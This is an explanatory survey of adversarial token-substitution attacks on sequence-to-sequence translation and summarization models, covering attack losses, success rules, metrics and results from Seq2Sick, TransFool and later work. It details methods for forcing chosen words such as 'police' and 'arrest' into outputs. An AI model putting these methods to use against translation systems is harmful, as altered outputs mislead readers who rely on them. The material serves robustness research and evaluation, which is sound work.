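# Adversarial attacks on sequence-to-sequence text models that change few input tokens

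## Sequence-to-sequence models and adversarial inputs

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that reads one text and generates another, token by token. A token may be a word, a piece of a word or a single character. The standard use is machine translation, but these models also summarize text. An adversarial attack on such a model changes the input slightly to cause a large or specific change in the output. The attacker often replaces or inserts only a few tokens.

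*Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the idea with an example from earlier work by Wallace and co-authors. An English-to-German system translates "Save me it's over 100°F" correctly. When the attacker changes 100°F to 102°F, the German translation gives the temperature as 22°C, so someone who reads only the German would think the weather is mild rather than dangerously hot. The altered English is still an ordinary sentence, but its meaning has changed slightly, so a stricter rule that requires the input to keep its meaning would exclude this attack.

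### From a sentence to its translation

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses the example "The green witch arrived", which a Spanish system should translate as "Llegó la bruja verde". A tokenizer first splits the English into tokens from a vocabulary fixed in advance. These four common words may well become four tokens. Rarer words are split into smaller pieces, as when one Google system split "Jet makers feud" into J, et, makers, fe and ud. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of entries, for example 58,100 in an English-to-German model tested in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?* (Peters and Martins, 2024).

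The model then looks up each token's embedding in a table of learned vectors. An embedding has 512 components in the base version of the Transformer, the architecture that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). The model also adds information about the token's position. From here on it works only with numbers, so an attacker can change a vector by any amount, but only the vectors in the table correspond to real tokens.

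The encoder, the first half of the network, transforms the four embeddings into four new vectors, each of which draws on the whole sentence. The decoder, the second half, uses those vectors and the output so far to score every vocabulary entry as a candidate for the next token. These scores are the logits. A softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If "Llegó" wins, it joins the output so far and the decoder scores candidates for the second position, and so on until an end-of-sentence token comes up. The probability of a whole output $y$ for an input $x$ is therefore a product:

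$$P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, built an early translator of this kind from two long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read tokens in order and carry a running state. Their encoder encoded the whole source sentence as one vector of fixed size. A Transformer's decoder can instead use the encoder's vector for every input token, through its cross-attention layers. Many recent translators are large language models with no separate encoder, so the source text is part of the context that the model continues.

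Greedy decoding, which chooses the most likely token at every step, can miss the most likely sentence. In a made-up example from Jurafsky and Martin, a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 as the first token and "ok" 0.4. Greedy decoding chooses "yes", whose best continuation has probability 0.4, for a total of 0.20. The output "ok ok" has a higher probability, 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. Beam search reduces this risk by keeping the *k* best partial outputs at each step and extending each with every vocabulary entry. Translation systems generally set *k* between 5 and 10. For an attacker, this means that a small change to a logit may leave the output unchanged or may lead the search to a different one.

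During training, the model predicts each output token given the *correct* earlier tokens, whereas in use it relies on the tokens it has already generated. This training method is called teacher forcing. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the correct token. Attackers often use teacher forcing too. For instance, the attack loss in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) assumes a correct translation up to each position and rewards an error at the next. This is convenient but approximate, because in real use an early wrong token changes the context for every later prediction.

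### The attack as an optimization problem

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, which show the direction to move each input embedding to most increase or decrease a given loss. With black-box access, the attacker has neither and must rely on the model's outputs, a different model they can inspect, or guesswork.

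Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, wrote the problem down for models that output sequences. Given an input $x$ and a desired output $y^*$, the attacker looks for the smallest change $z$ that brings the output close enough:

$$\min_z \|z\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|f(x+z)-y^*\|<\Delta$$

Here $f$ is the model and $\Delta$ is the error that the attacker will tolerate. One way to measure the size of $z$ is to count the positions it alters. A more flexible version replaces the strict condition with a weighted sum. In the notation of Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, the attacker solves

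$$\min_\delta \; L(X+\delta)+\lambda R(\delta)$$

where $X$ holds the input embeddings and $\delta$ the change to each. The attack loss $L$ is high while the attack is failing. The penalty $R$ grows with the change to the input, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them: a smaller $\lambda$ makes success more likely at the price of a more distorted input. The attacker's goal enters through $L$ and the idea of a "small" change through $R$, so many attacks differ mainly in how they fill in these two terms and how they search for a solution.

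Current work still uses the same general form. Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, train a language model to rewrite English sentences so that translation systems do worse on them. Their reward gives weight 1.0 to translation difficulty, 0.8 to similarity of meaning, 0.4 to similar length, and 0.5 and 0.2 to two separate grammar checks. The rewrites may change the whole sentence. In an earlier version, the reward kept rising as the rewrite came closer to the original, and the model learned to make only minimal edits and then collapsed sooner into repetitive output. The researchers replaced this with a similarity threshold. Minimal edits would be the goal, however, in an attack designed to change few tokens.

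Researchers first developed these ideas on image classifiers, and they are harder to apply to text generation. An attacker can shift every pixel value in an image by an amount too small to see, but words can't be changed by tiny amounts. "Witch" can only be replaced with a different string, such as "which" or "wizard". Michel and colleagues note that readers generally notice even a single altered character, and that text has no standard measure of distance like those for images. Gradients are also less useful for text because, as Papernot and colleagues found, the set of legitimate word embeddings is finite, so an attacker cannot simply move a vector to wherever the gradient points. Testing every possible change quickly requires a lot of computation, since with a vocabulary of 58,100, a ten-token sentence has about 581,000 variants that differ in one token and some 150 billion that differ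 in two.

The large output space of sequence-to-sequence models complicates attacks. An image classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, whereas a translator with $V$ vocabulary entries has $V^T$ possible outputs of length $T$. With a vocabulary of about 58,000 entries, there are about 4 × 10<sup>47</sup> possible ten-token outputs. Cheng and colleagues point out that if every sequence counts as a label, an attacker who wants one exact output is searching for a target of almost zero volume. A more practical goal is to make one chosen word appear anywhere in the output. Success is also harder to define than for a classifier, whose label is either right or wrong, because a sentence has many good translations and a changed output need not be a worse one.

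### BLEU, chrF and perplexity

The most common yardstick for translations is BLEU, which dates from 2002. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU*, compare an output with one or more human reference translations. They count how many of the output's n-grams (runs of *n* consecutive words) also occur in a reference, and divide by the number of n-grams in the output. A word earns credit only as often as it occurs in any single reference. Seven repetitions of "the" therefore score 2/7 against "The cat is on the mat", and not 7/7. With $p_n$ for these precisions, $c$ for the length of the output and $r$ for that of the reference,

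$$\text{BLEU}=\min\left(1,\,e^{1-r/c}\right)\cdot(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}$$

The first factor penalizes outputs that are too short. Scores run from 0 to 1, and many papers multiply them by 100.

The chrF score compares runs of characters in the output and the reference. It combines precision with recall, the share of the reference's character runs that appear in the output. The common variant chrF2 gives recall more weight and equals $5PR/(4P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall.

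Suppose the reference is "llegó la bruja verde" and an attack produces one of two wrong outputs. To keep the arithmetic short, the table uses only single words and word pairs for BLEU and character pairs within words for chrF2.

| Output | English meaning | Simplified BLEU | Simplified chrF2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| llegó la bruja roja | the red witch arrived | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| llegaron las brujas verdes | the green witches arrived | 0 | 0.85 |

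The "red witch" output matches three of four words and two of three word pairs, for a score of √(3/4 × 2/3), or about 0.71. The "green witches" output matches no whole word but recovers 12 of the reference's 13 character pairs, so the two measures disagree about which attack did more damage. Full BLEU would give both outputs zero, because neither shares a run of four words with the reference. Papineni and colleagues warned that BLEU scores for individual sentences often disagree with human judgment, and that BLEU needs to agree with it only on average over a test set. This makes BLEU hard to use for evaluating attacks, which work on one sentence at a time.

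BLEU scores from different papers are also hard to compare, because they depend on the number of reference translations and on how the metric is configured. In the original BLEU experiments, a human translator scored 0.35 against four references and 0.26 against two. Post (2018), *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, found that scores from common configurations differ by as much as 1.8 points on the 100-point scale, mostly because the configurations split and normalize the reference text differently.

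Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\text{PPL}=\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t\right)^{-1/T}$$

If a model gives four tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their perplexity is 2.8. An attacker who replaces the last token with one of probability 0.001 raises the perplexity to 11.2. Low perplexity suggests that text is fluent, but fluent text can still be wrong. When Peters and Martins fed French with swapped letters to several translation models, two of them kept producing fluent English even as the translations got worse.

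### Origins and purposes

Papernot and colleagues' 2016 experiments mostly concerned classification. They attacked an LSTM that labeled movie reviews as positive or negative. For a given word, they computed which direction to move its embedding to make the current label less probable, then substituted the dictionary word that was closest to that direction. Changing about 9 words per review, in reviews that averaged 71 words, flipped the label of all 2,000 training reviews. The altered reviews could read oddly. For example, the model classified "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" as positive. They tested a model with sequence output much less thoroughly, using 100 pairs of synthetic number sequences, and reported an illustrative example but no success rate.

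Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, brought the question to translation without using optimization. They swapped two neighboring letters in each word of four letters or more, added one keyboard typo per word, or inserted real spelling mistakes from Wikipedia edits and learners' writing. Nematus, a leading system at the time, scored 34.2 BLEU on clean German-to-English text. Its score fell to 3.4 with swapped letters, 0.6 with keyboard typos and 10.7 with the real mistakes. These changes require no access to the model, but they alter a large share of the words, so the results give little evidence of what a few well-chosen changes can do.

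People build such inputs partly out of concern for security, since an attacker who plants a false temperature in a translation can mislead anyone who relies on it. Increasingly, they also build them to test models. Zogaj and colleagues argue that standard translation benchmarks have become too easy to expose the weaknesses of current systems. They trained a language model to rewrite sentences so that they are harder to translate. On the WMT25 test set, its rewrites lowered the average score on COMET, a neural network's estimate of translation quality, from 0.63 to 0.48. Prompting the same model for harder sentences without the extra training gave a score of 0.64.

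The altered inputs can also serve as training data, with mixed results. Belinkov and Bisk trained a character-based German-to-English model on text with swapped letters, and its score on such text rose from 9.3 to 34.8 BLEU. It scored only 4.8 on keyboard typos, and did no better than before on real mistakes. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) had more success with real mistakes. Its training data left 60% of tokens clean and applied substitutions, swaps, deletions and insertions to 10% each. Deletions and insertions accounted for most of the improvement. This fits Belinkov and Bisk's manual check of a small sample of real German errors, in which about a third were missing letters, a type of error their synthetic noise did not include.

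Some current translation models appear much more fragile than others. Peters and Martins tested four systems on English-to-German translation, and all scored between 84.6 and 88.5 COMET points (here out of 100) on clean text. They estimated that a letter swap in every word would lower the score by 74 points for a small Marian model, from the family that many attack papers use, 22 for the multilingual translator NLLB, 19 for the language model Tower and 4 for GPT-3.5. Size does not fully explain the differences, since another multilingual model with 1.2 billion parameters did nearly as badly as the small Marian model. Tokenization may also contribute, because a one-letter typo can replace a familiar token with several unfamiliar ones. In a Marian model, keyboard typos raised the number of tokens per English word from 1.25 to 2.71. Random typos involve no search for damaging changes, however,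 so a model that withstands them may still fail on a token that an attacker chose using the model's gradients.

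## Untargeted attacks: what it means to make the output wrong

An untargeted attack aims only to make the output worse or different, so researchers have to decide how much worse or how different it must be. Roth and colleagues note that attacks on classifiers have agreed goals, whereas attacks on sequence-to-sequence models do not. The word "untargeted" also varies in meaning. Michel and colleagues use it for attacks that lower a model's score against a reference translation, while Cheng and colleagues require only that the output differ from the original output. Cheng and colleagues also have a "non-overlapping" attack, which tries to change every word of the output. Roth and colleagues class it as targeted, although the attacker doesn't choose the new words.

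### Three success rules

Under the loosest rule, an attack succeeds if the output changes at all. Cheng and colleagues left this rule out of their experiments because their method meets it 100% of the time. They also cite an earlier attack that met it for 98.8% of translations and 76.24% of summaries by changing one word. The rule is nearly trivial to meet because a sentence has many acceptable translations whose probabilities may be close, so a small change to the logits can replace "the" with "a" and count as a success. Even a perfect translator would fail this test, because if an attacker changes "Oregon" to "Quebec" in the input, a correct translation has to change too.

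A stricter rule requires a large loss of quality. *TransFool* (Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard, 2023) counts an attack as successful if the translation of the altered sentence has less than half the BLEU score of the original translation, with both scored against the same human reference. The search stops only when the score has fallen to 0.4 times the original. This margin helps because the altered sentence may split into different tokens when it is fed back to the model as ordinary text.

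Sadrizadeh and colleagues present their rule as similar to one in Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*. That rule also uses a ratio of BLEU scores, but for nearly the opposite purpose. It applies to attacks that remove or replace one chosen word, and it requires the new translation to stay close to the original, so that turning the whole sentence into gibberish does not count as a success.

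Cheng and colleagues describe their non-overlap rule as requiring an output that shares no words with the original. Their formula is weaker because it compares the two outputs position by position. It requires only that the model score some other token above the original token $s_t$ at every position $t$ up to the original length $M$.

These rules can disagree completely. Suppose a model's original output, "police arrest two men in london", matches the reference exactly, so its BLEU score is 1. The table applies the rules to four invented outputs.

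| New output | Any difference | BLEU below half | No word in the same position |
|---|---|---|---|
| police arrest two men in oslo | yes | no (0.76) | no |
| police arrest 2 men in london | yes | yes (0) | no |
| british police arrest two men in london | yes | no (0.81) | yes |
| storm kills three women in oslo | yes | yes (0) | no |

Writing "2" for "two" changes nothing for the reader, but it breaks every run of four words and so reduces BLEU to zero. Some software smooths the score for short sentences, but one common method would still give only 0.38, below half. The wrong city misleads the reader but comes at the end of the sentence, where it breaks fewer runs. Adding "british" at the start shifts every later word by one position, so the output passes the non-overlap test with all six original words intact. The headline about a storm gets every detail wrong, yet it fails that test because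 "in" is still the fifth word.

A large fall in BLEU is also weak evidence that an attack chooses its changes well. Ebrahimi and colleagues attacked character-level translators by altering every word that an operation could change, either using gradients or at random. On clean text, the models scored 37.5 BLEU for French and 31.8 for German, using beam search. When the attack inserted a character into each word of French text, the English translations scored 4.74 with gradients and 4.85 without. When it swapped neighboring letters in German, random changes did slightly more damage, leaving a score of 4.74 against 4.94 with gradients. They concluded that untargeted attacks are a poor way to compare attackers when the translator is so brittle. However, these attacks changed most of the words, and an attacker who may change only two or three has more to gain from choosing them well.

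### Three losses

BLEU and word matches change in jumps, so an attacker can't follow their gradients. Attacks therefore use a smoother quantity, the attack loss. Two of the main losses start from the probability that the attacked model gives to the correct token $y_t$ after reading the altered input $x'$ and the correct tokens before it:

$$p_t=P(y_t \mid x', y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

Sadrizadeh and colleagues average the logarithms of these probabilities over the $m$ tokens of the reference translation and look for the input that makes the result as low as possible:

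$$L_{\text{ref}}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log p_t$$

This is the usual training loss with its sign reversed. The attack changes the input to make correct translations less likely, while keeping fixed the model parameters that training would adjust.

Michel and colleagues start from the chance of a mistake. If the output is correct so far, the model makes an error at position $t$ with probability $1-p_t$. Multiplying these probabilities and taking the logarithm gives a quantity that the attacker tries to make as *high* as possible:

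$$L_{\text{err}}=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log(1-p_t)$$

The loss for the non-overlapping attack uses logits instead of probabilities, and the model's own original output instead of a human reference. Let $z_t^{(v)}$ be the logit of vocabulary entry $v$ at position $t$. The original token $s_t$ loses its place when its logit is lower than that of its strongest rival, which means that the difference between the two is negative. Cheng and colleagues add up these differences, with a floor at $-\epsilon$, and minimize the total:

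$$L_{\text{non}}=\sum_{t=1}^{M}\max\left\{-\epsilon,\; z_t^{(s_t)}-\max_{v\neq s_t}z_t^{(v)}\right\}$$

This is a hinge loss. It falls linearly until a competing token leads by the margin $\epsilon$, then stays flat, so the attacker gains nothing more at that position and can concentrate on the others. According to Cheng and colleagues, a larger margin generally makes the new output more confident and the attack more successful, but takes more iterations.

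Suppose an attacker has changed one word of "The green witch arrived", whose correct translation is "Llegó la bruja verde". The table gives invented logits for a vocabulary with only three candidates at each position, with $\epsilon$ set to 1.

| Correct token | Its logit | Rivals' logits | $p_t$ | $\log p_t$ | $\log(1-p_t)$ | Hinge term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llegó | 3 | 1, 0 | 0.84 | −0.17 | −1.86 | 2 |
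| la | 4 | 0, 0 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −3.34 | 4 |
| bruja | 1.5 | 2, 0 | 0.35 | −1.05 | −0.43 | −0.5 |
| verde | 0 | 3, 0 | 0.05 | −3.09 | −0.05 | −1 |

Other words now score higher than "bruja" and "verde", while "Llegó" and "la" still have the highest scores in their positions. The hinge term for "verde" has reached its floor of −1. The term for "bruja" has not, because the highest-scoring alternative is only half a point above it.

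The attacker can now choose between two further edits. Edit A raises the score of the highest-scoring alternative to "verde" from 3 to 6. Edit B lowers the score of "Llegó" from 3 to 1 and raises that of its highest-scoring alternative from 1 to 2.

| Loss | Before | After edit A | After edit B | Preferred edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_{\text{ref}}$ (lower is better for the attacker) | −1.1 | −1.8 | −1.4 | A |
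| $L_{\text{err}}$ (higher is better) | −5.7 | −5.6 | −4.1 | B |
| $L_{\text{non}}$ (lower is better) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | B |

Edit A leaves the most likely token at every position unchanged, because "verde" was already less likely than another token. Edit B replaces a correct output token with a wrong one. Edit A is still the stronger attack by mean log-probability, because the log-probability of an already unlikely token can keep falling without limit.

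These losses behave differently because they have different derivatives with respect to the correct token's logit. The derivative of $\log p_t$ is $1-p_t$, which is close to zero when the model is confident in the correct token and close to one when the model already gives it little probability. The derivative of $\log(1-p_t)$ is $-p_t$, which is largest in magnitude for tokens the model is still confident about. The derivative of the hinge loss is constant until a rival token's logit exceeds the correct token's by the required margin, and then it is zero.

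An attack can work well even if its loss sometimes favors useless edits, as long as it also checks the real output. Sadrizadeh and colleagues translate each new candidate sentence during their search and compute its BLEU score, which takes about 27 translations per input sentence on average.

### What the losses leave out

Both $L_{\text{ref}}$ and $L_{\text{err}}$ rely on teacher forcing. In the example, the model's scores for the third position are conditioned on the prefix "Llegó la". If edit B leads the model to begin with "La" instead, it will continue from "La", and none of the later terms in the loss will apply. It might then write "La bruja verde llegó", which is also a good translation, or a bad one. The product behind $L_{\text{err}}$ also isn't the probability of a real series of mistakes, because each factor is computed as if none of the earlier mistakes had happened.

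The same gap exists in training. *Generalization in Generation* (2019) uses the term exposure bias for the mismatch that may result when a model trained with teacher forcing has to continue from its own output. *Beyond Error Propagation in Neural Machine Translation* (2018) distinguishes this mismatch from error propagation, the build-up of mistakes it can cause. Researchers have disagreed about how much exposure bias matters in practice. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) defined it in terms of accumulated errors and found that models trained with teacher forcing accumulate them. These papers study ordinary text generation, but if the same holds under attack, a teacher-forced loss will often underestimate the damage from an early mistake, though it can also overestimate it, as in the "La bruja verde llegó" example.

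The hinge loss partly avoids this problem. In the model that Cheng and colleagues describe, the decoder receives its own previous output, so the logits at each position depend on the tokens the model has actually generated. But the gradient is computed with those earlier tokens held fixed, so it doesn't reflect how a different first word would change the rest.

Beam search adds another mismatch, because an original token can score below another token at some position under greedy decoding and still appear in the sentence that beam search selects. Ebrahimi and colleagues used greedy decoding to compute their gradients because with beam search the gradients would have to pass through all the competing partial outputs, which takes more computation.

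### How often the non-overlapping attack succeeded

Cheng and colleagues tested their attack on summarization and English-to-German translation, using word-level LSTMs from before Transformers became standard. The summarizer had two layers of 500 units and was trained on 380,000 pairs from Gigaword, a news collection. The translator was trained on 453,000 sentence pairs. Both used a beam width of five. The attack minimized the hinge loss with projected gradient search, which moves the input embeddings and then maps them back to real words. A group lasso penalty kept the number of changed words low.

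| Test set | Inputs | Average length in words | Success rate | Average words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword (summaries) | 1,000 | 30.1 | 86.0% | 2.17 |
| DUC2003 (summaries) | 624 | 35.5 | 85.2% | 2.90 |
| DUC2004 (summaries) | 500 | 35.6 | 84.2% | 2.50 |
| Multi30k (translation) | 500 | 11.5 | 89.4% | 3.5 |

The attack succeeded most often on translation, but it also changed a much larger share of the input there. Dividing the number of changed words by the average length gives about 7% to 8% for summarization and 30% for translation. The BLEU overlap between the altered and original inputs was also much lower for translation, at 0.35 compared with 0.77 to 0.83 for summarization. In one example, the attack changed "A child is splashing in the water" to "A children is unionists in the water", an obvious change that leaves a sentence even a good translator could hardly make sense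 of.

The altered news texts stayed closer to normal English as measured roughly by average perplexity, which rose from 102 to 114 on DUC2003 and from 121 to 149 on DUC2004. But each text had only two or three changes in more than 30 words, so the average may hide one very odd word.

The success rates look less impressive in light of the examples that Cheng and colleagues print. These are their three summaries from the non-overlapping attack:

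| Original summary | Summary after the attack | Words in the same position | Words in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| asia 's leaders are a man of the world | a vision for the world | none | a, the, world |
| milosevic orders army back to barracks | nato may not attack kosovo | none | none |
| floods on yangtze river continue | flooding in water recedes in river | none | river |

The Milosevic example is the only one whose new summary shares no words with the original. The attack replaced "ordered" with "jean-sebastien", which removed the main event from the article. The new summary is based on a later part of the same sentence, where observers suggest that Milosevic may avoid an attack by the alliance.

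In the first example, the attack changed "asia" to "lynn" in a sentence about Mahathir Mohamad, a prime minister with "a bold vision". The new summary shares three of its five words with the original and is arguably better, since the original, "asia's leaders are a man of the world", makes little sense. The flood example is more clearly harmful. The article reports that flooding remains serious although water levels have fallen in places, but the attack changed the summary from one that says floods continue to one that suggests they are receding.

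Position matters in the same way in the German output for the sentence about the child. The original translation is "Ein Kind im Wasser", and the translation after the attack begins "Kinder sind in der Wasser". "Wasser" has moved from fourth place to fifth, so it doesn't count as a match.

A model can therefore satisfy the rule by inserting one word at the start of its output, as in the invented headline about British police. This shifts every other word by one position, so each position holds a different word than before, as long as no two neighboring words in the original are the same. The reported rates of 84.2% to 89.4% measure how often outputs differ from the original at every position. Cheng and colleagues don't report how many outputs shared no words with the original, or how many were wrong, and both numbers could be considerably lower.

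Software that implements the rule can also give different results. TextAttack, a library of attacks on language models, cuts both outputs to the length of the shorter one, counts the positions that differ, and divides by the length of the original output. The attack succeeds only if the result is 1, so an attack that makes the output shorter can never succeed. Two of the three printed summaries would therefore fail, "a vision for the world" with a score of 5/9 and "nato may not attack kosovo" with 5/6. Only the longer one about the flood would pass.

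### Measuring the damage without a threshold

Many studies report the average fall in quality instead of, or alongside, a success rate. Michel and colleagues define a relative decrease,

$$d=\frac{s(y,y_M)-s(y,\hat y_M)}{s(y,y_M)}$$

where $s$ is a score such as BLEU or chrF, $y$ is the reference, and $y_M$ and $\hat y_M$ are the translations before and after the attack. They set $d$ to zero if the score rises. Dividing by the original score makes results for different languages easier to compare. French-to-English translation, for instance, tends to score higher than Czech-to-English to begin with, so it has more points to lose.

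The half-BLEU rule counts an attack on a sentence as successful when $d$ exceeds 0.5, but the average of $d$ doesn't determine the success rate. An average of 0.45 could mean that every translation lost 45% of its score, in which case no attack succeeded, or that 45% of translations fell to zero and the rest didn't change, in which case the success rate is 45%.

The choice of score matters at least as much, because the same altered sentences can lower BLEU far more than chrF. In one experiment by Sadrizadeh and colleagues, on an English-to-French Marian model, they lowered BLEU by 57% and chrF by 23%. As with the "green witches" earlier, chrF gives credit for words that match only in part. When Michel and colleagues let their attack substitute any word, it lowered chrF by 24% to 27% for LSTM and Transformer models across three language pairs. That attack is therefore not necessarily weaker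 than one that halves BLEU in most cases.

Relative decreases are still used to measure attacks. In *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) report success rates for attacks on classifiers but relative falls in BLEU and chrF for attacks on translation. These falls exceed those of earlier methods by up to 0.64 and 0.62, respectively.

Other recent work no longer compares the new translation with the old reference. In *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty*, Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues (2026) replace tokens to make English texts harder to translate, then estimate how well each translation fits the *new* text. Their loss combines Sentinel, a neural network that predicts from the source text alone how well systems will translate it, with terms that favor grammatical sentences. It includes neither a reference translation nor the attacked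 model. The search is therefore free to change a sentence's meaning. In one example, "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today" became "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today", and a reference for the first sentence would be useless for judging a translation of the second.

Kalikman and colleagues measured the effect with xCOMET, another learned estimate of translation quality. Across three translation models and five target languages, the average score fell from 0.93 to 0.82. Paraphrases scored 0.88, and difficult texts that a language model wrote on request scored 0.86. Thirteen multilingual annotators confirmed that the translations were worse, but found the altered texts somewhat less natural than those from the simpler methods.

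An attacker who optimizes a learned score may still not make the output worse. Zogaj and colleagues trained one version of their rewriting model only to lower the Sentinel score. It achieved the lowest Sentinel score of all their models, but the average COMET score of the translations rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66. Versions trained on the estimated quality of actual translations did lower COMET. The best of them used the average estimated quality across two translation systems, NLLB and a Marian-type model from Helsinki, and it damaged each system's translations more than a version trained on that system alone.

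## Targeted attacks: adding chosen words, removing content and changing the overall meaning

Success is easier to judge for a targeted attack than for an untargeted one. If the attacker wants the word "police" in the output, it is either there or not, so there is no need to decide how far a BLEU score should fall. Roth and colleagues list several goals of this kind, such as changing one particular output word, replacing chosen words with others, and introducing chosen words anywhere in the output. Other attacks change the sentiment or topic of a whole translation, or make the model leave out a sentence.

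However, an attack can pass the test even if the model made no mistake. For example, a translator may correctly output "police" because the attacker wrote about police in the input.

### Making chosen words appear

Cheng and colleagues give the example of an English sentence about a policeman who helps protesters. If the German translation has "verhaftet" (arrests) instead of "hilft" (helps), a single wrong word reverses the story. Their keyword attack tries to produce such words and lets each one appear at any position in the output. For a single keyword $k$, it minimizes

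$$L=\min_{t}\,\max\left\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y\neq k}z_t^{(y)}-z_t^{(k)}\right\}$$

where $z_t^{(y)}$ is again the logit of vocabulary entry $y$ at output position $t$. This is the hinge loss of the non-overlapping attack with two changes. The keyword now has to beat its strongest rival, so the difference has the opposite sign. And because one appearance is enough, the loss takes the minimum over positions instead of the sum. The gradient therefore comes only from the position where the keyword is closest to winning.

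If an attack adds up the losses for several keywords, two keywords may be pushed toward the same position. In one published attack, a summarizer's original output was "north korea enters fourth winter of food shortages", and the attacker wanted "police" and "arrest" to appear. The table gives invented logits for the first three positions, with $\epsilon$ set to 1.

| Position | Original word | Its logit | Logit of "police" | Logit of "arrest" | Term for "police" | Term for "arrest" |
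|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | north | 5 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | korea | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | enters | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Both keywords are closest to winning at position 2, so the total loss is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Suppose the next edit raises "police" to 5 and "arrest" to 4.8 at that position. "Police" wins, so its term is 4.8 − 5 = −0.2, and the term for "arrest" is 5 − 4.8 = 0.2. These terms cancel whichever word is ahead, as long as the gap is within $\epsilon$. The loss has therefore fallen from 1.5 to 0 and its gradient is zero, even though the output contains only one of the two keywords.

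Cheng and colleagues solve this with a mask $m_t$, which turns the term for position $t$ into infinity if a keyword already has the highest score there:

$$L_{\text{keywords}}=\sum_{i=1}^{|K|}\min_{t}\; m_t\left(\max\left\{-\epsilon,\; \max_{y\neq k_i}z_t^{(y)}-z_t^{(k_i)}\right\}\right)$$

In the example, "arrest" can no longer use position 2. Its next lowest term is 3, at position 3, so the total loss rises to 2.8 and the gradient starts to push "arrest" up at position 3. Once each keyword leads by at least 1 at its own position, the loss reaches its minimum of −2. The real attack ended this way, with the summary "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages". Taken literally, the formula also masks position 2 for "police", which would make the attack look for a second place for a word already in the output. Cheng and colleagues say the mask applies to the *remaining* keywords, and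 the example follows their explanation.

They tested the attack on the same LSTM models and test sets as the non-overlapping attack. They picked keywords at random from the output vocabulary, leaving out words like "a" and "the", and counted an attack as successful only if every keyword appeared in the output. The table gives the success rates, with the average number of changed words in parentheses.

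| Test set | One keyword | Two keywords | Three keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gigaword (summaries) | 99.8% (2.04) | 96.5% (4.96) | 43.0% (8.86) |
| DUC2003 (summaries) | 99.6% (2.25) | 87.6% (5.57) | 38.3% (9.35) |
| DUC2004 (summaries) | 99.6% (2.21) | 87.8% (5.1) | 37.4% (9.3) |
| Multi30k (translation) | 100% (1.8) | 91.0% (4.0) | 69.6% (5.3) |

Adding one keyword to the output requires changing about two input words, which is 7% of an average Gigaword text and 16% of an average Multi30k sentence. Adding three keywords to a translation requires changing 5.3 words out of 11.5, nearly half the sentence. The changes also make the inputs much less fluent. On DUC2003, average perplexity rose from 102 to 160 with one keyword and to 352 with two, but only to 114 with the non-overlapping attack.

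The near-perfect success rates for one keyword come from attacks on word-level LSTMs. When Cheng and colleagues attacked a subword Transformer, the success rate for one keyword was 17% lower and the altered inputs were less similar to the originals.

### Choosing the easiest position

Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, also let the keyword appear anywhere but use a different loss. They find the output position where the keyword's logit is closest to the highest one, then minimize the negative logarithm of the keyword's probability there (its cross-entropy). They choose the position again after each change to the input. For example, if an edit meant to put "police" in the second position makes the first position easier, the attack switches to the first. Success rates dropped sharply when they fixed the position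 in advance. The objective also includes a similarity term that compares the old and new tokens using embeddings from a language model.

Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked Marian models, which are Transformers, on 1,000 English sentences for each target language. One test used the same keyword for every sentence, "guerre" in French or "krieg" in German, both meaning "war". The other tests used the *n*th-most-likely keyword, an idea from Ebrahimi and colleagues. The attacker ranks the candidates for an output position by their logits and takes the *n*th as the keyword, so the keyword differs from sentence to sentence. Sadrizadeh and colleagues chose the position where the *n*th candidate scores closest to the first.

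| Keyword | French, new attack | French, Seq2Sick | German, new attack | German, Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "war" | 99.29% | 86.68% | 83.84% | 27.41% |
| 2nd most likely | 76.13% | 69.26% | 78.60% | 68.66% |
| 10th most likely | 80.84% | 63.93% | 75.25% | 61.71% |
| 100th most likely | 85.50% | 61.87% | 80.83% | 62.58% |

The new attack succeeded more often in every test. It was also faster, taking 8.2 seconds to insert "guerre" compared with 38.4 seconds for Seq2Sick.

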